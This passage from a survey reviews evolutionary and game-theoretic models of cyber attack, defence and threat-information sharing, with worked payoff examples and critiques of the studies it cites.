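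The similarity scores measure shared code, and the model treats them as the probability that an exploit for one system works on another. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that this is not a direct mapping. The later study also redraws the outcome in every match, so an exploit for Fedora can work on Debian in one match and fail in the next, although neither system has changed. A real exploit would be more consistent. If the program drew the outcome once per game, some attackers with a Fedora exploit could always break into Debian and others never could.

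The simulated attackers have advantages that real ones would lack. A population can play thousands of games against the same schedule, and each attacker always knows which platform is running. Winterrose and colleagues suggested adding errors to these observations, as Miller did with his false reports, and letting the defender adapt.

Nobody compared the evolved strategies with the behaviour of real attackers. The testbed experiments of 2014 used real exploits, but the researchers launched them at random times and did not adapt the attacks to the defence. Okhravi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that evaluations of moving-target defences should combine abstract analysis, simulation, testbed experiments and measurements in operational systems. They also wrote that attackers' reactions to a new defence still needed study.

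## 2015 to 2026: models in which cyber attackers and defenders both adapt

In the 2014 simulations only the attackers evolved, while the defender followed a fixed rule. Later researchers let both sides adapt. In 2015, for example, George Rush and colleagues published CANDLES, a network simulation in which the strategies of attackers and defenders evolve together. Miller needed only one population because his machines all had the same two moves and the same aim, but attackers and defenders have different moves and opposing aims, so each side has its own population.

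### Two populations that score against each other

O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, give an example of an algorithm in which the two sides take turns:

1. The program creates a random population of attackers and another of defenders.
2. It selects attackers, mutates and recombines them, and tests the offspring against the current defenders.
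3. If the best new attacker does better than the worst old one, it takes that one's place.
4. The defenders go through the same steps, now facing the updated attackers.
5. The program returns to step 2.

The researcher has to decide how many opponents each candidate meets. With 100 attackers and 100 defenders, testing every pair takes 10,000 simulated engagements per generation. Giving each candidate a single opponent takes only 100, but then survival can depend on which opponent a candidate happens to draw. If candidates meet several opponents, the researcher also has to combine the results into one score. An average favours strategies that do well against typical opponents, while counting only the worst result favours strategies that don't do badly against any opponent.

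### How two populations can run in circles

A very small game shows what can go wrong. The defender runs system A or system B, the attacker holds an exploit for one of them, and the attack succeeds if the two match (the attacker's score comes first):

| | Defender runs A | Defender runs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit for A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Exploit for B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose a strategy's share of its population grows in proportion to its score, as in Linster's simulations, and that attackers update before defenders. At the start, half the attackers have the exploit for A and 70% of defenders run A.

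| Generation | Attackers with the exploit for A | Defenders running A | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 6 | 50% | 70% | 50% |

After six generations both populations are back where they began. Each shift improved a side's score against its current opponents, but neither side made lasting progress. The two sides' scores always add up to 1, so the cycle doesn't change their total, whereas cycles between cooperation and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma change the population's total payoff.

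O'Reilly and colleagues list three other common failures. The first is forgetting. If most defenders run B for long enough, a small population of attackers can lose the exploit for A and have to develop it again when the defenders return to A. The second is disengagement, which happens when one side always wins. If every defender switches to a third system that neither exploit can break, all attackers score 0, and selection can't favour the more promising ones. The third is that attackers can specialise in beating some defenders and neglect the rest.

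The usual remedies are to keep an archive of old opponents, let some weaker strategies survive, have candidates compete only with neighbours on a grid, and monitor the run for signs of trouble. In the example, an archive with equal numbers of A and B defenders would reduce the swings. If half of an attacker's test opponents came from the archive, the exploit for A would score 0.4 instead of 0.3 when only 30% of current defenders run A.

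### Attacks and defences written in a grammar

The machines of 2014 have a fixed number of states and a string of fixed length. O'Reilly and colleagues at MIT replaced them with programs generated from a grammar. In their RIVALS framework, the researcher writes a grammar that defines the form an attack or a defence can take and the options for each part. A list of integers determines which options are used, and evolution acts on that list.

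In a simplified grammar, an attack might read "disable *server* for *time*", where the server is web, mail or database and the time is 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A list of numbers, such as 4, 2, determines the choices. Each number is divided by three, and the remainder selects an option, counting from 0. The 4 leaves 1, which selects the mail server, and the 2 leaves 2, which selects 60 seconds. To study a different kind of attack, the researcher changes the grammar, the simulated network and the scoring, but keeps the same algorithm. Security experts can also read the grammar and object to its assumptions, which would be very hard with a string of 148 bits.

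O'Reilly and colleagues describe three case studies:

| Case study | Attackers choose | Defenders choose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFRACTED: overloading a peer-to-peer network | Which servers to disable, and for how long | How the network routes its traffic | The best attacker differs with the ranking criterion |
| AVAIL: malware in a network divided into segments | Number, strength and duration of attacks | Where to put critical devices, and how sensitive the monitoring is | Strong attack patterns that nobody had identified beforehand, and layouts that limit the delay |
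| DARK-HORSE: an intruder who scans a network | Which addresses to scan, how many and how fast | Numbers of subnetworks and decoys, and where the real machines sit | Settings that make detection much more likely, and scans that are harder to detect |

The case studies are good evidence that the method can find attacks a designer had overlooked. But they report their results in words, without effect sizes, so they don't show how much better the evolved defences are than ordinary ones.

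Scores from different generations are not comparable, so a run produces no clear champion. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore store the strategies from many runs, play selected attacks against selected defences, and rank them by several criteria. In the example from DIFFRACTED, the attacker with the best combined score was not the one with the best minimum score.

Of the ten security projects in the survey's comparison table, eight coevolve two or more populations. Only Winterrose and Carter use finite-state machines, and their defenders do not evolve. The grammars are easier to read, but in their simpler form they cannot react to an opponent during play, as Miller's machines could. In AVAIL and DARK-HORSE, each side fixes its plan before the engagement. Only the more complex attacks and defences in DIFFRACTED adapt to events during it.

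### State tables against evolved code

The same group later compared the two approaches. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, used CybORG, a simulator for training automated attackers and defenders. Five defending agents protect a network in which simulated employees try to work. The defenders lose points, and the attackers gain them, when an employee cannot do a task. (CybORG's ready-made attackers are also finite-state agents, though limited ones according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025).)

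One kind of controller is a table that gives the probability of each action in each state. An attacker's state records its progress against a target machine, from knowing that the machine exists to having full control of it. Hemberg and colleagues call these controllers finite-state machines, but the researchers fix the states in advance and evolve only the action probabilities. Miller's algorithm also evolved the transitions, so what a state meant and what a machine remembered could evolve too. The other kind of controller is a short piece of Python code generated from a grammar and made mostly of "if" statements.

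The evolved code scored about ten times as high as the state tables. Hemberg and colleagues suggest that the state tables may be a limited representation, but some of the code's advantage may come from better information. The code could also use counts of connections, files and discovered machines, and it scored even higher when given more of them.

They also compared evolution on one side with coevolution. When only one side evolved, its scores rose higher and stayed there. Under coevolution, the highs and lows of both sides shrank and the scores fluctuated. A good attacker scores less against defenders who have adapted to it, so these results do not mean that coevolution produced worse strategies. When only the defenders evolved, the random first generation already contained a team with the best possible score of 0, so selection had almost nothing to improve against the fixed attackers.

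The experiments were small, with ten candidates per population, six trials, and as few as 20 generations. Hemberg and colleagues did not test the evolved teams against opponents from outside the run, so the experiments do not show whether coevolution makes strategies more robust. Greater robustness is the main reason to use coevolution despite the extra computation it requires.

In one variant, a language model mutated the code. At first it inserted functions that did not exist. It made sensible changes only after the researchers supplied the grammar, asked for larger changes and told it to act as a security expert. Even then, attackers that evolved this way against a fixed defender scored lower than those that evolved with ordinary random mutation. The models used were GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, which are now old.

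Other researchers have built the contest around language models. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), the evolving strategy is an instruction to a model that writes phishing messages, and simulated victims learn from the messages they receive. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models help to evolve programs that fight one another in the game Core War. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) covers work in which evolved prompts attack an AI model's safeguards and the successful prompts help to train its defence.

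### When attackers and defenders have no memory

A simpler approach leaves out machines and programs and asks only whether attacking and defending pay. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, gave each side two choices. Attackers attack or stay away, and defenders pay for protection or do without. Payoffs without fines are as follows, with the defender's first:

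| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0, 0 | −w, b_a − c_a |
| **Defence** | b_d − c_d, 0 | v·b_d − (1 − v)·w − c_d, (1 − v)·b_a − c_a |

Here w is the defender's loss from a successful attack and v is the probability that the defence works. The costs of attack and defence are c_a and c_d. The attacker's benefit from a success is b_a, and the defender's benefit from avoiding a breach is b_d. Each benefit exceeds the corresponding cost. Within each population, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average.

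| Stable outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Defence and attacks both continue | (1 − v)·b_a > c_a and v·(b_d + w) > c_d |
| Defence without attacks | (1 − v)·b_a < c_a |
| Attacks without defence | v·(b_d + w) < c_d |

(The article's text has 1 + v in the second condition, but it should be 1 − v according to the article's own stability calculation.) If the second and third conditions both hold, the outcome depends on how common attack and defence are at the start.

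With w = 1, b_d = 0.8, c_d = 0.3, b_a = 0.7 and c_a = 0.2, attacking a protected system earns an average of 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15 if the defence works half the time, so attacks continue. The attacker's average payoff becomes negative once the defence works more than 1 − 0.2/0.7 ≈ 71% of the time.

Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of parameters. Continued defence and attack was the most common stable outcome, at 39.8%. Attacks on unprotected systems were most common when the defence worked about 10% of the time, and defence without attacks when it worked about 90% of the time. The frequency of each outcome depends on the ranges from which the parameters were drawn, so it is not an estimate of how often that outcome occurs in practice.

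The assumptions make defending worthwhile even when nobody attacks, so a state without attacks or defence is never stable. The populations also cannot cycle as they do in the game with systems A and B, because defenders would have to drop their protection once the attacks had stopped.

Adding an expected fine of 0.1 for every attack, successful or not, made defence without attacks the most common outcome. The fine has the same effect as raising the cost of attacking by 0.1. Bashir and colleagues conclude that even a small chance of enforcement can matter a great deal. However, the expected fine is the chance of being caught times the penalty, so if the police catch 1% of attackers, the penalty would have to be 10, ten times the largest loss a defender can suffer in the model.

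### Agents who attack and defend

In July 2026 the same team published *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026), which models agents that play both attacker and defender, as a national cyber agency might. Each agent has one of four strategies: attack and defend, only attack, only defend, or do neither. When two agents meet, each takes a turn as attacker and a turn as defender, and its payoff is the average over the two roles. Agents tend to copy others who earn more.

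Three parameters had the largest effect on the outcome: the cost of an attack, the attacker's benefit and the effectiveness of AI-assisted defence. The value of the asset, the cost of defence and the defender's benefit mattered less. This fits the model's payoffs, in which the victim's loss does not affect what the attacker gains. Attacking a protected agent has a negative expected payoff when the defence works with a probability above 1 − c_a/b_a, the same threshold as in the 2025 model. The link to AI is only an interpretation of this probability, so any other protection with the same success rate would have the same effect.

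Giving agents both roles changes the game fundamentally. Take w = 1, b_a = 1, c_a = 0.2, b_d = 1, c_d = 0.4 and a defence that works half the time. Two agents who both protect themselves then face these payoffs (for the row agent):

| | Other agent refrains | Other agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| **Attack** | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each agent earns 0.15 more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither attacks. If the defence works 90% of the time, an attack loses money and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

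Bashir and colleagues compared a population in which everyone can meet everyone with a 100 × 100 grid on which agents meet only their four neighbours. In the mixed population, several strategies were common over wide ranges of the parameters, and the changes between them were gradual. On the grid, the changes were abrupt, and agents who defend without attacking won over a much larger range. Bashir and colleagues credit network reciprocity, the advantage that cooperative players gain from having one another as neighbours. García and van Veelen had found a similar benefit when players met their own kind more often.

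The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The mixed population had 100 agents and ran for about 300 updates per agent, while the grid had 10,000 agents and ran for about 30,000 each. Chance has a larger effect in the smaller population, which could explain some of the gradual changes. The snapshots of the grid over time don't settle the matter either, because the payoffs alone would predict the pattern in one set. In that set, attacks on protected agents no longer bring a net gain once the attack cost reaches 0.35. Attackers persisted at a cost of 0.2, declined at 0.4 and had almost vanished at 0.7.

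The payoffs are also inconsistent. In Bashir and colleagues' formula, an agent benefits from its own defence, but in their printed payoff matrix, its payoff depends instead on whether the other agent defends. One result fits the matrix better. When attacks were least profitable, the mixed population ended up neither attacking nor defending, although by the formula a defender would have earned 0.5 more per meeting. If the simulations used the matrix, defending helped an agent's neighbours without reducing its own payoff, and that alone could explain why defenders did so well on the grid.

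### What carries over from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Miller's encoding works for any game in which a player chooses among a few actions and observes a few events, so it would apply unchanged to the dilemma between two attacking and defending agents. The first bit of each state would stand for refraining or attacking, and the two next states would depend on whether the other agent attacked. The agents in the 2026 model have no memory, so they cannot play Tit for Tat, and only structure could sustain restraint. Finite-state machines would let them retaliate, but would also introduce perception errors, since an agent may blame the wrong attacker.

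Strategies in the cyber models also have limited memory. Being unable to count rounds helps both players in a long Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the 2014 simulations it helped only the defender.

The methods for reading evolved machines also apply here, with one exception. A researcher can count the accessible states in an attacker's machine and look for absorbing states, in which the attacker would use one exploit for the rest of the game. Cooperation reciprocity has no counterpart, because neither player has a move that helps the other.

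For the same reason, we should not expect cooperation to emerge in such games. In the game with systems A and B, an attacker who picks an exploit by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever the defender does, and a defender who tosses a coin limits any attacker to the same success rate. So neither side can win more than half the time in any equilibrium, however often they play. Tit for Tat works because its user can withhold cooperation that the opponent wants, but when every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, there is no cooperation to withhold.

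Attacks often destroy more than the attacker gains, though, which gives the two sides something to bargain over. With the payoffs of the 2025 example and a defence that works half the time, permanent conflict earns the defender −0.4 per round and the attacker 0.15. If instead the defender leaves the system open in two rounds out of five, and in the other three the attacker stays away while the defender keeps its protection in place, the defender averages −0.1 and the attacker 0.2, so both do better. The arrangement resembles tribute, and patient players could enforce it by threatening to return to conflict. It requires the same two players to meet repeatedly and recognise each other, whereas Bashir and colleagues assume random meetings between players without memory. The attacker would also still profit at the defender's expense, so evolved "cooperation" of this kind would not be a security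 success.

### Defenders who share information

Defenders have a more attractive reason to cooperate with one another. A firm that reports how attackers broke in helps other firms protect themselves, but the report may cost it customers and reputation. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma with any number of firms. In the simplest version, each firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and pays L if it discloses itself. For two firms the payoffs are:

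| | Other firm discloses | Other firm conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose** | G − L | −L |
| **Conceal** | G | 0 |

With G = 3 and L = 1, two firms that both disclose earn 2 each, but a firm earns more in any single round by concealing. If the firms can see each other's behaviour and stop sharing permanently after any firm conceals, disclosure is an equilibrium when the weight on the next round, δ, is at least L/G, or 1/3. If N firms all respond this way, the minimum δ falls to L/((N − 1)G), or 1/27 for ten firms. The gain per firm would shrink if the reports overlapped, a case that Naghizadeh and Liu also consider.

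Because firms cannot directly see whether a report is complete, Naghizadeh and Liu add a monitor, such as a government agency or research group, that publishes a rating of each firm and sometimes gets it wrong. For example, the monitor might accuse an honest firm 5% of the time and a concealing firm 70% of the time. If the two firms stopped sharing for ever after any accusation, they would disclose only if δ were at least 0.47. With δ = 0.9, their average payoff would be about 1.07 per round instead of 2, because false accusations would soon end the agreement.

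Naghizadeh and Liu avoid most of this loss by never punishing both firms at once. After an accusation, their strategies shift future gains from the accused firm to the other one, so the firms' combined gains stay high. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full disclosure this way, and that the same is true of groups of more than two firms without a monitor, if the firms can tell each other what they have observed. A firm's payoff never depends on its own report, so it has no reason to lie about the others.

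The proofs show that such agreements can hold, but they don't show that firms would reach them or how patient the firms must be. In Ioannou's simulations, populations with frequent false reports usually ended in Always Defect. Those simulations used different payoffs and strategies, but they are a reason not to predict cooperation just because a cooperative equilibrium exists.

In *An evolutionary game-theoretic framework for cyber-threat information sharing*, Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues (2015) studied how sharing spreads. In their model, a firm decides whether to join an exchange. Only members benefit from what other members share, so the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm does better by joining only if enough others have joined. If sharing costs x, membership costs c and two members who meet each gain an extra g, firms join once the fraction of firms that are members exceeds (x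 + c)/g. For x + c = 0.9 and g = 1.8, the threshold is one half.

Tosh and colleagues recommend that the exchange pay firms to join until membership passes this threshold, and charge a fee afterwards. Their model assumes that members share honestly, whereas the firms in Naghizadeh and Liu's model are tempted not to. A real exchange would probably have to attract enough members and then get them to report fully. Malicious organisations could also join and use the shared threat data for their own attacks, a case that Thakkar (2020) considers in *Game Theoretic approach applied in Cybersecurity Information Exchange Framework*.
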